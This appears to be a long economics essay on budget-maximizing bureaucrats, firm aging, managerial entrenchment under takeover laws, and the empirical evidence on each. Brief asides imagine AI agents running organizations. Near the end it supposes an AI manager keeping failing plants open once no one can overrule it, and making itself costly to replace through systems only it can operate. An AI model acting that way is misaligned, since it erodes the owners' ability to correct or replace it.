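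The bureau gains an advantage by offering the legislature a whole year's output for a whole year's budget. A shopper who finds apples too expensive can buy fewer, but the legislature must accept or reject the whole package. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, which disputes the theory, the economist David Friedman explains how the bureau forces this choice. The bureau knows its own costs and the legislature doesn't, so the bureau finds the largest output the legislature would still consider worth the money, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

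Let *q* be the bureau's output. The legislature values it at aq − bq², so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The lowest possible cost of producing it is cq + dq². The efficient output is where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

a − 2bq = c + 2dq, which gives q = (a − c)/(2(b + d)).

The bureau goes further, because a larger output can justify a larger budget. It can expand until the total value only just covers the total cost:

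aq − bq² = cq + dq², which gives q = (a − c)/(b + d).

This is twice the efficient output. For example, let *a* be 100, *b* be 1, *c* be 60 and *d* be 0. The efficient output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, leaving the public a surplus of 400. The bureau produces 40 units, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400, leaving no surplus. The last unit costs 60 and is worth only 20. The bureau produces too much, but an auditor would find no waste because it produces everything as cheaply as possible.

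This expansion stops when the legislature gains nothing from more output. In the example, that happens at 50 units, which the legislature values at 2,500. If the bureau's cost per unit fell from 60 to 40, it would produce those 50 units for 2,000 on a budget of 2,500. The other 500 would be waste, and the bureau would have no reason to look for savings. Niskanen concluded that new bureaus should watch their costs closely, while older ones, or those facing a rapid increase in demand, wouldn't care.

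That prediction applies to aging only if costs fall or demand rises as a bureau gets older. Otherwise, as Conybeare (1984) notes in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, the model explains why a budget is too large but not why it keeps growing. The bureau in the example would produce 40 units every year until the cost of its output or the amount the legislature would pay for it changed.

An AI agent that wanted nothing for itself would also choose 40 units if it managed a bureau, knew the bureau's costs better than the legislature did, and had a local objective that rewarded each unit of output. Niskanen proposed lowering the pay of the most senior 5 percent of a bureau's staff when its budget rose for the same output, which would have no effect on staff who draw no pay. He also proposed letting bureaus compete for each other's work, which would weaken the take-it-or-leave-it offer whatever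 the staff wanted.

### What officials might want instead

In 1974 the economists Migué and Bélanger objected to Niskanen's model. If the bureau spends its whole budget on producing 40 units, nothing is left for the comforts that were supposed to make a large budget attractive. According to *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*, a Spanish-language review by Cornejo Rallo (2021), Migué and Bélanger therefore assumed that officials also want a discretionary surplus, the part of the budget above the minimum cost of the output. Officials can't take this money home, but they can spend it on travel, a driver or staff they don't need. Niskanen later accepted this revision.

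In the example, the revised model implies that a bureau interested only in its discretionary surplus would produce the efficient 20 units, charge the full 1,600 they are worth and spend 400 on itself. A bureau that wanted both output and surplus would produce between 20 and 40 units. The public loses 400 in every case, through excess output in Niskanen's model but possibly through excess staff in the revised one.

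The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumed that officials are self-interested, but he argued that they have little reason to maximize their budgets. Much of a department's money often goes straight to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies, and does nothing for the people who run the department. Campaigning for a bigger budget also takes effort, and officials who don't campaign benefit too. In his bureau-shaping model, senior officials prefer interesting policy work in a small group close to the government's leaders. They may even hand routine work to other agencies, along with its staff and budget. A ministry's headcount could then fall while the total number of administrators across government stayed the same.

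Pay rules also weaken the connection between an official's income and the budget. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, describe how American federal employees are paid under a national plan, with raises and promotions based largely on length of service. Doubling a bureau's budget doesn't double anyone's salary, although it may create senior posts that officials can move up to. According to Cornejo Rallo, Niskanen had revised his list by his 1971 book and no longer claimed that larger budgets made a bureau easier to manage or change. This revision matters if officials want their work to be easy, as some evidence on entrenched company managers suggests they do.

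### How a legislature can resist

Niskanen's result also depends on a passive legislature. Conybeare shows that a bureau produces too much only if it can extract the full value of every unit, and may produce less than a private industry if it can't.

How far the bureau can expand depends heavily on what happens when the legislature refuses its offer. Niskanen assumed that the legislature gets nothing, but it is more realistic to assume that last year's budget continues. Suppose last year's output in the example was 10 units at a cost of 600. The legislature values them at 900, so it has a surplus of 300 and will reject any offer that leaves it with less. The most the bureau can get approved is 30 units. If last year's output was instead the efficient 20 units, the bureau can't expand at all.

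A legislature can also hide information. *The sponsor strikes back*, a 1990 thesis, shows that it can gain by understating how much it wants the bureau's service. In the example, a legislature that convinced the bureau that *a* was 80 would be offered 20 units for 1,200, the efficient output at cost. Miller and Moe modeled bargaining between the legislature and the bureau in 1983 and found that a budget-maximizing bureau need not produce too much. They concluded that government growth depends mainly on how the legislature organizes itself and oversees its bureaus. An excessive budget could therefore have a structural cause, the legislature's own procedures, and persist even if the bureau had entirely new officials.

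### What the tests found

Niskanen tested his model in 1975 by looking at merged bureaus, since a merger removes a competitor. Some received larger budgets than they would have if they had stayed separate. This fits his theory, but politicians might merge bureaus whose work they already plan to expand.

Conybeare proposed a better test, based on the price elasticity of demand for a bureau's output, which is the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price per unit rises 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 1, the bureau could get a larger budget by producing less and charging more per unit, so a bureau that maximized its budget should have an elasticity of at least 1. A survey of three studies containing 19 estimates found only 6 above 1. Taken literally, this means that most of these bureaus produced more than a budget maximizer would. Conybeare thought it more likely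 that they had less bargaining power than Niskanen assumed. Most of the studies covered local governments, whose sponsors may know more about costs than a national legislature does.

Another approach measures how much growth remains after accounting for public demand. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites Borcherding's 1977 finding that rising demand, estimated from income, wealth and population, explained only about half of the growth of the public sector. Budget-maximizing officials could explain some of the rest, but so could lobbies, new technology and anything else the estimate left out.

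Kiewiet's chapter appeared in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion. Other contributors examined how governments cut budgets, whether public-sector unions affect spending, and how officials vote. These subjects test different parts of the theory, since officials might want larger budgets but fail to get them, or might get them because voters want them too.

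Evidence on what officials want also counts against Niskanen. In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the opinions of senior American federal executives with those of the public. The executives generally wanted less government spending than the public did, even on matters their own departments handled. This is hard to reconcile with a general desire for larger budgets, but it is weaker evidence about conduct, because an executive can favor lower spending in a survey and still request more money for the department.

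## Company data on age, profit and productivity

Published accounts let researchers follow the profits, costs and investment of thousands of companies over decades. Unlike administrative headcounts, these data can show whether an organization performs worse as it ages. Researchers have used them to test three explanations of decline with age: that factions inside a firm take a growing share for themselves, that its rules and routines become harder to change, and that the existing business takes up its managers' attention. Listed companies grow more slowly as they age, and their market value falls relative to their assets. Researchers disagree about whether they also become less profitable or less efficient.

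### Why a simple comparison misleads

The simplest test compares old and young firms in the same year, and in Denmark it makes aging look like an advantage. *Old firms and the relationship between age and size* (Rozsypal and Andersen, 2025) uses government records on Danish firms of every size from 1992 to 2022. The average 30-year-old firm was 15 percent larger than the average 10-year-old firm, and the average 60-year-old firm was almost five times as large as the average 30-year-old.

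Averages like these can rise even if no firm grows. Suppose 50 firms with 2 employees and 50 firms with 10 employees start in the same year, so the average is 6. If 40 of the small firms and 10 of the large ones close over the next 30 years, and the rest stay the same size, the survivors average 8.4 employees. Small Danish firms did close more often than large ones.

Selection can also make old firms look worse. Loderer and Waelchli compare takeovers to lions hunting antelopes. If the lions prefer young antelopes and catch the slow ones, the surviving young antelopes will be faster on average than the old ones, even if no antelope slows down with age.

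Firms founded at different times may also differ permanently. Danish firms founded in the late 1950s are unusually large, and they are the only ones in the study old enough to have reached 60. Their size might reflect when they started rather than their age. It might also reflect selection, because a firm founded in 1957 appears in the records only if it survived until 1992.

Following the same firms over time removes the permanent differences, but it creates another problem, because a firm gets a year older every calendar year. Let *a* be a firm's age, *t* the year and *c* the year it was founded, so that a = t − c. Suppose each has a straight-line effect on profit:

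y = αa + πt + γc.

For any number *k*, the equation

y = (α + k)a + (π − k)t + (γ + k)c

gives exactly the same profits, because ka − kt + kc is zero. For example, firms might lose 0.1 percentage points of profitability with each year of age. The same figures would result if aging had no effect, profitability fell everywhere by 0.1 points a year, and each year's new firms were 0.1 points better than the previous year's.

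Researchers cannot determine which description is right by collecting more data. They can detect a bend in the relationship, such as growth that slows after ten years, but they can estimate the overall slope only by making an assumption about the other two trends.

### Profit at listed American companies

Loderer and Waelchli studied 82,845 annual observations of 10,930 listed American companies from 1978 to 2004. One of their measures was return on assets, which is operating income before depreciation divided by total assets. They adjusted for the industry median and compared each company with itself in other years.

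Return on assets fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year during the first ten years after listing and by about 0.1 points a year after that. These estimates hold the previous year's return constant, which hides part of the effect if aging had already lowered that return. Without this control, the effect roughly doubled and a company lost 3.3 points over its first 20 years, which would be a substantial loss given the average return of about 12 percent. Tobin's q fell by 0.6 over the same 20 years, compared with a sample average of about 1.6.

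The decline also appeared when Loderer and Waelchli counted age from incorporation, and when they looked only at large companies in the S&P 500. But it varied considerably between periods. From 1986 to 1995, return on assets rose by about 0.2 points a year in the first five years after listing and then barely changed. Over the whole period, return on assets declined with age at high-tech, telecommunications and financial companies, but manufacturers and retailers showed no clear decline. Utilities became more profitable with age, perhaps because older ones have more influence with their regulators. If a general process of decay caused the decline, it should depend less on the decade and the industry.

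The overall slope is also uncertain because the regressions control for both permanent differences between companies and the calendar year. In their 2013 paper with René Stulz, Loderer and colleagues left out the controls for permanent differences, explaining in a footnote that age would otherwise be collinear with the year effects, making their effects impossible to separate. A statistical program can still produce a slope by dropping one of the year effects, but that slope depends on an assumption about the time trend. Measuring profit against the industry median doesn't solve the problem. If each generation of new companies were more profitable than the last, the median would rise, and an old company with steady profits would appear to decline.

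To check whether takeovers explained the result, Loderer and Waelchli repeated the analysis using only companies with above-median profits, which acquirers should mostly leave alone. These companies also declined, by between 0.06 and 0.2 points a year. This makes the takeover explanation less likely, but the test selects companies by the outcome it measures. A company drops out in any year its return falls below the median, which can distort the estimated decline.

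### Signs of rigidity and rent-seeking

Loderer and Waelchli suggested two explanations, which could both be true. One is that successful companies write down what worked as rules and best practices, which makes them more reliable but less able to notice when they need to change. If so, as companies age, their costs should rise, their sales should grow more slowly, and they should spend less on research and keep older equipment.

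The other explanation is Olson's, that rent-seeking factions accumulate with age. If it is right, older companies should have weaker shareholder rights, larger boards and higher-paid chief executives. Their workforces should also grow more slowly if managers avoid conflict by protecting existing jobs.

The table shows how a typical company would differ between 5 and 30 years after listing if its size and other characteristics stayed the same. The first six rows are the evidence for rigidity, and the last four are the evidence for rent-seeking.

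| Measure, relative to the industry median | Change from year 5 to year 30 | Sample average, unadjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of goods sold, as a share of sales | +4.1 points | 65.6% |
| Overhead, as a share of the market value of assets | +9.3 points | 30.2% |
| Sales growth per year | −11.4 points | 8.7% |
| Research and development, as a share of sales | −0.9 points | 5.3% |
| Investment, as a share of assets | −4.0 points | 8.1% |
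| Age of fixed assets | +0.2 years | 4.7 years |
| Index of weak shareholder rights | +1.8 | 9.1 |
| Board size | +2.7 directors | 8.8 directors |
| Chief executive's pay, in 1978 dollars | +$64,000 | $415,000 |
| Employment growth per year | −11.7 points | 6.5% |

The fall in sales growth is the largest of the supposed signs of rigidity, but about half of it comes between years 5 and 10. Companies often list to raise money for an expansion, so growth is likely to be fast just afterwards and slower later. Equipment barely aged. Part of the increase in overhead comes from measuring it against the value investors put on a company's assets. If a company spends $30 million on overhead and its assets are valued at $100 million, the ratio is 30 percent. If investors then value the same assets at $77 million, the ratio rises to 39 percent with no additional spending.

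The higher cost of goods sold is better evidence that something inside the company got worse. But return on assets fell by about 2.8 points in both high-tech and low-tech industries, whereas rigid routines should do the most damage where technology changes fastest. Loderer and Waelchli suggest that high-tech companies may face more threats and handle them better.

The evidence for rent-seeking has similar problems. If managers had gained power over the owners, that would explain the weaker shareholder rights and higher pay. It would also explain the lower investment and research, since both take effort and involve risk, but so would rigidity. Slower hiring could mean that managers want a quiet life or that the company is losing customers.

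Loderer and Waelchli also looked separately at companies whose chief executive had held the job for less than four years. These executives had had little time to entrench themselves, yet profitability still declined with company age. This counts against the idea that a long-serving chief executive causes the decline, although a new one may inherit a board and many managers who have been there for years.

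### A chief executive with limited time

The 2013 paper replaced these explanations with a model of attention. A chief executive has a fixed amount of time, *T*, and spends *e* of it on new growth opportunities and the rest on the existing business. Right decisions about growth earn the company *A*, and right decisions about the existing business earn it *B*. Wrong decisions earn nothing. The probability of being right is P(e) for growth and R(T − e) for the existing business. Both probabilities rise with the time she spends, but each additional hour helps less than the one before.

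She receives a share *s* of whatever the company earns, so her expected income is

s[P(e)A + R(T − e)B].

She does best when another hour would be worth the same in either activity:

P′(e)A = R′(T − e)B.

The left side is the expected gain from spending one more hour on growth, and the right side is the expected loss from taking that hour from the existing business.

For example, suppose *T* is one working day and each probability is the square root of the fraction of the day she spends on that activity. The condition then becomes e/(1 − e) = (A/B)². If growth and the existing business are each worth $10 million, she spends half the day on each and has a 71 percent chance of being right about growth.

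Now suppose the company goes public and uses the money to build the factories it had planned. The existing business is now worth $20 million. She cuts the time she spends on growth to a fifth of the day, and her chance of being right about it falls to 45 percent. The owners should approve, because expected earnings are $22.4 million, compared with $21.2 million if she had kept splitting the day equally.

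The shift can also reinforce itself. When the chief executive has little time for the work of inventive employees, the best of them leave and *A* falls. If *A* falls to $5 million, she spends only about 6 percent of the day on growth.

Her share *s* cancels out of the condition, so she would divide her day the same way whether she received 1 percent of the earnings or all of them. The model also assumes that she uses all her time, so laziness doesn't explain her choice. The cause is structural in this model, and an AI agent that managed the company and wanted only to maximize these earnings would make the same choice.

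The result depends on a short horizon. Loderer and colleagues assume that the chief executive serves for one period and that her pay cannot depend on later ones. A chief executive who cared about the company's distant future would take the loss of inventive employees into account and might protect more time for growth. An AI agent scored on each year's earnings would have no reason to do either, so scoring agents this way could make the structural problem worse.

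The other important assumption is that *T* is fixed and one person makes all the decisions. Real chief executives delegate, although they still decide which of their deputies' proposals to support. A company managed by AI agents could run more copies of an agent when it had more to manage. This should weaken the effect, unless the copies' decisions had to go through a single agent or human owner who became the new bottleneck.

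### How the attention model did in tests

Loderer and colleagues tested the model on 10,219 listed American companies between 1978 and 2009. They usually left out the first four years after listing so that the excitement of a new listing wouldn't drive the results. In an estimate that did include those years, q fell from 2.07 in the fourth year to 1.82 in the seventeenth, a decline of 12 percent, or just under 1 percent a year. The relationship between age and q was negative and statistically significant in 24 of 38 industries and significantly positive in only two (textiles, and candy and soda).

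After adjusting for industry and calendar year, Loderer and colleagues found that only 30 percent of companies ever exceeded the highest q of their first four years after listing. Some would have fallen short even without decay, because owners tend to list a company when investors are enthusiastic, and the best of four years usually includes some luck. But most companies had many later years in which to beat that record, and q fell no more slowly at companies that spent more on research.

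The model also predicts when q should fall faster or more slowly with age. Competition should slow the fall because it lowers *B*, the value of the existing business. After large cuts in import tariffs, q fell with age at less than a quarter of the previous rate. It fell faster for companies in states that strictly enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival. This also fits the model, because an old company that needs inventive people has more trouble hiring them in those states. A test using state takeover laws also matched the model's prediction.

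Lazy management could also explain the tariff result, since competition would force managers to work harder. Loderer and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that laziness cannot explain why older companies seem more efficient. A company twice as old as another in the same industry and year had about 3 cents more in sales per dollar of assets, a small difference compared with the average of $1.42. Older companies also had a lower cost of goods sold per employee, but this is weak evidence of efficiency, because a company can lower that figure by employing more people than it needs.

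Managers in older companies also showed little sign of taking more for themselves. Older companies paid out more of their income to shareholders and held less cash. Their chief executives earned about 6 percent less than those of younger companies, after adjusting for sales, performance and the previous year's pay. Older companies had larger boards and weaker shareholder rights, but adding these measures to the regression did not remove the fall in q.

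These results partly contradict the 2010 paper, in which costs and pay rose with age. Return on assets declined from the beginning in that paper, but in the 2013 paper it rose until about 12 years after listing, then fell relative to the industry. Much of the difference may arise because the 2010 paper compared each company with itself in other years, while the 2013 paper compared older companies with younger ones. If inefficient companies tend to disappear, the older group will look efficient even though its members have not improved. The claim that efficiency does not decline with age is therefore less secure than the claim that q falls.

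### Firms outside the stock market

Listed companies are a small and unusually successful group. Half of the observations in Rozsypal and Andersen's Danish study are of firms with four or fewer full-time employees. When Rozsypal and Andersen controlled for permanent differences between firms, the advantage of age disappeared. The typical firm grew for about ten years, stayed roughly the same size for another ten and then slowly shrank.

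Rozsypal and Andersen also tried to separate the effects of age, calendar year and founding year directly. In their preferred estimate, they assumed that calendar time had no straight-line effect on firm size, and again found that firms grew for about ten years and then shrank. They rejected other assumptions because those implied implausible changes from year to year. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the decline after age ten rests partly on their judgment about the Danish economy. A smaller firm also isn't necessarily a worse one. A builder who replaces staff electricians with a subcontractor, for example, may earn more with fewer employees.

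For productivity, the best evidence covers almost the whole American private sector outside farming. Alon, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Older and Slower*, used census records from 1996 to 2012 and measured productivity as revenue per employee. They followed groups of firms of the same age and divided each group's productivity growth into three parts:

growth = change within firms + reallocation + selection.

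The change within firms is the average improvement among survivors. Reallocation is the gain when more productive firms take a larger share of the group's employment, and selection is the gain when less productive firms close. Both can raise the group's average even if no firm improves. Suppose two firms have ten employees each, and one earns $80,000 per employee while the other earns $120,000, for an average of $100,000. If five people move from the weaker firm to the stronger one, the average rises to $110,000. If the weaker firm closes instead, the average rises to $120,000.

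Productivity in the youngest groups grew by about 15 percent in the first year. This growth advantage shrank by almost two-thirds within five years and nearly disappeared within ten. Reallocation accounted for roughly two-thirds of the growth and selection for one-third, while improvement within firms contributed almost nothing. Alon and colleagues point out that their method may understate improvement within firms, because it removes industry-wide trends and counts a gain as reallocation if firms that were already productive pull further ahead.

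A growth rate near zero means that productivity has stopped rising, not that it is falling. The estimates for firms up to age 30 did fall slightly below zero, but they were less precise because there were fewer years of data. Among all firms aged 16 or more, annual productivity growth was 2.3 points lower in 2005–2012 than in 1996–2004. That drop may reflect the American economy in those years more than aging, since the comparison is between firms of similar ages in two periods.

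European results are also mixed. *Firm dynamics and productivity by age* (2025) found that new Irish firms caught up with established ones in productivity within five years, in both manufacturing and services. The closure of unproductive young firms raised overall productivity in services, but closures in manufacturing lowered it, mainly because of older firms. This suggests that some of the older manufacturers that closed were still relatively productive, so the survivors are not necessarily the best of their generation.

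Coad, Segarra and Teruel's 2013 study of Spanish manufacturers, *Like Milk or Wine*, found that older firms were more productive, but their sales and productivity grew more slowly. Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that firms slow down with age than that they decline. Growth reliably slows, while productivity mostly levels off and whether profit rises or falls depends on the method used.

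### What company accounts can reveal about motive

If a company cuts research from 6 to 5 percent of sales as it gets older, the research figure in its accounts would not show why. The chief executive may want a quieter life, or she may be cutting research to meet a profit target for the year. She may also have judged correctly that the existing products need the money and her time more.

Measures of governance are only slightly more informative. A larger board could be full of the chief executive's friends, or include experts that a more complicated business needs. High pay could be a rent or the price of a capable manager. The pay results in the two American papers are also opposite, although their authors and data largely overlap.

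Low pay for chief executives would not rule out self-interest elsewhere in the company, since middle managers can enjoy comfortable jobs and unnecessary staff without affecting the chief executive's salary. Loderer and colleagues accept that established divisions may protect their turf, but doubt that this is a general explanation, because older companies did not seem less efficient in their core business. However, that comparison includes only the old companies that survived, so it is open to the selection problem.

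The attention model shows that growth opportunities can shrink without selfishness, and the tariff and non-compete results are consistent with it. Those results don't rule out selfishness, which could also affect the same companies. Separating the causes would require comparing companies with similar assets and structures but staff who wanted different things. Every company in these panels employed people with salaries and careers, so the data include no comparison with staff who lack them, as AI staff would.

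## Takeover laws as natural experiments on entrenched managers

Researchers can learn what managers want by observing what they do when they become harder to remove and little else about the company changes. Thirty American states came close to creating these conditions between 1985 and 1991 by passing laws that hindered hostile takeovers. Early studies found that protected managers ran their companies less efficiently and avoided difficult decisions. Later research has questioned whether the laws had much effect.

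### How managers make themselves costly to replace

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe how managers can protect themselves by choosing manager-specific investments, which are worth more under the current manager than under a replacement. Owners lose the difference if they fire him, so he can demand higher pay, larger perquisites and more freedom to set strategy.

Suppose a standard factory would be worth $120 million whoever ran it. A factory designed around the chief executive's expertise would cost the same to build, but it would be worth $115 million under him and $90 million under anyone else. The owners should prefer the standard factory. But once he has built the specialized one, firing him would cost them $25 million, so he can take almost that much for himself before they would gain by replacing him.

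Owners may also entrench a manager deliberately. If they promise to pay her in ten years, she has to believe they won't fire her first. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* argues that giving her some control makes such a promise credible.

A hostile takeover lets a buyer remove entrenched managers by purchasing shares directly from the shareholders, against the managers' wishes. Even managers who never receive a bid may work harder for fear of one. Their own shares give them little reason to, because most own only a small part of the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large public companies in which 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent. A chief executive who owns 2 percent and wastes $10 million of the company's money loses only $200,000 of his own, much as Olson's small coalitions bear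 little of the damage they do.

Giving managers more shares doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can use the votes to keep their jobs. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, found that among 371 large American companies in 1980, Tobin's q rose with the board's ownership, then fell, then rose slightly. This pattern could reflect entrenchment, but directors may also choose to hold more shares in certain kinds of company. A change in the law is more informative because individual managers usually don't choose it.

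### A larger empire or a quieter life

Empire-building theories assume that managers want to run a larger company, much as Niskanen's officials want a larger budget. If so, managers who no longer feared a takeover would open plants, buy other companies and keep old plants running.

The economist John Hicks suggested another motive in 1935, when he called a quiet life the best of all monopoly profits. Closing a plant means laying people off and perhaps fighting a union. Opening one means finding a good project, learning about a new market and possibly upsetting the balance of power among senior managers. A manager who wanted to avoid this work and conflict would open and close fewer plants, and might pay workers more to prevent disputes. The other theory also predicts fewer closures, but it predicts more openings.

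Protection from takeovers might also make a company more efficient. Employees may be more willing to learn skills that are useful only at their company if they don't expect a new owner to cut their wages, and managers may invest more patiently. If these benefits were large enough, productivity would rise after a takeover law.

### How the laws created a comparison

The laws, called business combination laws, apply to a buyer who acquires a large stake in a company without the board's prior approval. The buyer must wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. In the 1980s, buyers often borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company, so the delay made many bids hard to finance.

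A company is covered by the law of the state where it is incorporated, even if all its plants are elsewhere. Bertrand and Mullainathan give the example of two plants in New York, one belonging to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company gained protection, although both plants faced the same local economy. The effect of the law is then

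effect = (after − before, protected plant) − (after − before, unprotected plant).

If wages rose by 5 percent at the first plant and 3.7 percent at the second, the estimated effect would be 1.3 percentage points. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that wages at the two plants would have changed by the same percentage without the law.

The assumption could fail if states passed these laws because their companies were already in trouble. The political history makes this less likely, since the lobbying often came from a single company that feared a takeover. Arizona's law was known as the "Greyhound Bill" because Greyhound executives had practically written it.

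### What protected managers did

Bertrand and Mullainathan combined company accounts with Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, giving about 224,000 annual observations. After a takeover law passed, production workers' wages rose by 1.3 percent at the plants of protected companies. Wages in head offices and other administrative units rose by about 4 percent.

Protected companies also closed or sold fewer plants. The chance of losing a plant in a given year fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 9 percent. The rate of adding plants, whether built or bought, fell by 1.9 points, compared with an average of about 6 percent. These changes roughly canceled out, so the companies' size did not change significantly. Capital spending at existing plants did not change significantly either.

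Bertrand and Mullainathan measured productivity by comparing each plant's output with its labor, capital and materials, then ranked plants within each industry. Protected plants fell 1.3 percentiles, for example from the 50th to just below the 49th. Return on capital fell 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21 percent. Both declines were larger two or more years after the law than in the first year, so they don't look like a temporary disruption.

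The fall in openings is the main evidence against empire building. However, employment in administrative offices rose by roughly 10 percent, which suggests that managers may have wanted larger staffs around them but not more factories. This evidence is weaker because the office records cover only four separate years and don't include the offices' locations.

Managers may have cared more than shareholders did about employees they saw every day, so the higher wages don't prove that managers were selfish. Such concern would also make them hesitate to close plants, but it wouldn't explain why they opened fewer new ones. A preference for a quiet life explains both the reluctance to close plants and the drop in openings.

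Some of the estimates depend on how companies and plants are compared. The fall in return on capital nearly disappeared when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed large and small plants to follow different trends. The increase in production workers' wages lost statistical significance when they included only companies whose states eventually passed a law. Plant openings were also unusually common in the year before a law passed, which suggests that protected and unprotected companies were already on different paths.

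### The effect of competition

If protected managers seek a quiet life at the expense of profits, they should have less room to do so in a competitive industry. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested this with the same 30 laws and the accounts of 10,960 companies. They measured concentration by summing the squared market shares in each industry, so a higher number means less competition. The sum is 0.25 for four companies of equal size (4 × 0.25²) and 0.01 for 100.

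Return on assets fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points after a takeover law passed, from a typical level of 7.4 percent. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth of industries and by 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth. Wages, overhead and input costs rose only in industries with little competition. Giroud and Mueller suggest that managers in those industries avoided haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments. They found no sign of empire building, since investment, asset growth and acquisitions did not change.

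Investors seem to have expected the laws to reduce profits in less competitive industries. Around the first newspaper reports of the laws, share prices in the least competitive third of industries fell 0.67 percent relative to the market, while the change in the most competitive third was small and statistically insignificant. This makes it less likely that the drop in profitability came only from changes in accounting.

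### Slower aging under the same laws

Loderer and colleagues used business combination laws to test their theory that limited attention makes q fall with age. They argue that shareholders can easily see a bad year in the existing business but can't easily judge progress on a new idea, so the threat of a takeover pushes managers toward the existing business. If a law reduces that threat, managers can give more time to growth. Loderer and colleagues found that q did fall more slowly with age under these laws, as their theory predicts.

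This finding and the evidence that protection made companies less efficient can both be true, because the studies measure different things. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate a change in a plant's current performance, while Loderer and colleagues estimate how quickly a company's market value relative to its assets, or q, declines. Protection could worsen performance at first and still slow the later decline in q. Suppose a law immediately lowers q by 0.05 but reduces its annual decline from 0.02 to 0.015. The protected company's q would be lower than it would have been without the law for the first ten years, and higher after that.

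Some tension remains over growth. Managers with more time for new opportunities might be expected to open more plants, but they opened fewer. They could have put the time into research or new products, which plant records don't show. If entrenchment were the main reason q falls with age, more protection should have made it fall faster. Loderer and colleagues' result is better evidence against that explanation, though it doesn't show that entrenchment is harmless.

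### Legal objections

All of these studies assume that managers had little protection before the laws and much more afterward. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, object that the amount of protection also depends on a state's other takeover laws, the company's own defenses and court decisions. Some companies also lobbied for the laws, so for them the change did not come from outside.

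An earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), uses Massachusetts to illustrate the problem. The state passed a strict takeover law in 1976, and the Supreme Court invalidated laws of that kind in 1982. Massachusetts added a different law in 1987 and passed its business combination law in 1989. A study that starts in 1976 and treats every year before 1989 as unprotected gets about half of those years wrong. Thirty-eight states had early laws like the 1976 one.

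Many companies could also use a stronger defense, the poison pill. Once a hostile buyer's stake passes a set limit, a pill lets the other shareholders acquire new shares on favorable terms, which dilutes the buyer's stake and makes the takeover extremely expensive. Cremers, Sepe and colleagues (2025), in *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, count pills among the most powerful takeover defenses. A board can adopt one in a day, so even a company without a pill is protected by a "shadow pill." Delaware's highest court approved pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law, so some legal scholars think the law added almost no protection.

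Karpoff and Wittry disagree, because using a poison pill can damage directors' careers and a law may spare them from using one. But when they accounted for the legal background, business combination laws no longer had a significant effect on four of the seven company measures they examined, including return on assets.

### Problems with the timing

The standard method can also mislead because the states passed their laws in different years, so it sometimes compares newly protected companies with companies that were already protected. Suppose a law lowers profitability by one percentage point a year for several years. State A passes its law in 1986 and State B passes one at the end of 1990. Profitability falls by one point in both states in 1991, so comparing them suggests that B's law had no effect.

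In *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, Baker (2025) repeated Karpoff and Wittry's tests with methods that exclude such comparisons and follow companies from five years before a law to five years after. Little evidence remained that business combination laws changed any of the seven measures. In several cases, companies were already developing differently from the others before they gained protection. A newer version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, reaches the same conclusion.

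The differences that existed before the laws are a bigger problem for the early studies than the use of companies that were already protected. When a law's effect grows over time, using those companies usually hides part of that effect, so it can't easily explain why researchers found one. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for differences before the laws, but their test singled out only the year immediately before.

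Baker did not show that the effects are zero. For laws endorsing poison pills, one estimate of the change in return on assets ranges from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, which includes effects as large as those Giroud and Mueller reported for business combination laws. Baker also used measures from company accounts, and so did not retest the results on wages, plant openings or plant closures. The plant results are the strongest part of the original evidence because they compare plants in the same local economy and hold when Delaware companies are excluded. But if the laws gave managers almost no extra protection from takeovers, even those results must have another explanation, and the absence of empire building would be weak evidence of what managers want.

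### Protection from removal is not age

Despite these doubts, takeover laws provide the clearest evidence in company data that managers' personal interests can harm an organization. The laws did not change a company's products or staff, so if its managers started avoiding hard decisions after the laws passed, the most likely reason is that they had always wanted to.

An AI manager that didn't mind effort, conflict or being replaced would have no reason to seek a quiet life. Weaker oversight could still change its behavior if its target differed from what the owners wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for uninterrupted production might keep failing plants open once nobody could overrule it. It could also become costly to replace without trying to, if it designed the company's systems in ways that only it could operate efficiently.

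The laws don't show whether managers become entrenched as a company ages. They protected companies of all ages incorporated in a state at the same time, and even without them a founder can be entrenched in a young company or a chief executive easy to dismiss in an old one. Entrenchment could explain decay with age only if protection accumulated over time or did more harm in older companies. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In a review of takeover defenses, Karpoff and Wittry report that the defenses' costs and benefits change over a company's life. Morck and colleagues found that older companies had a lower q when a member of the founding family ran them, although their data cover only one year and can't show whether family management was the cause.

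## Pay, promotion and investment records on coalitions inside firms

Olson's theory fits a company if groups of its staff can organize, win something at their colleagues' expense and keep it. Researchers have looked for such groups in personnel files, pension records and divisions' investment figures. The records show that long-serving staff can block other people's promotions and that well-connected managers get more money for their units. It is less clear that either happens because a group organized to bring it about.

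### Which groups can organize

A division can organize more easily than most of the lobbies Olson described. It already has a leader, whom the company pays for the time spent lobbying and who can reward subordinates for helping. Like a small lobby, a division that earns only a tenth of the company's profit also has reason to ignore most of the damage it does to the company.

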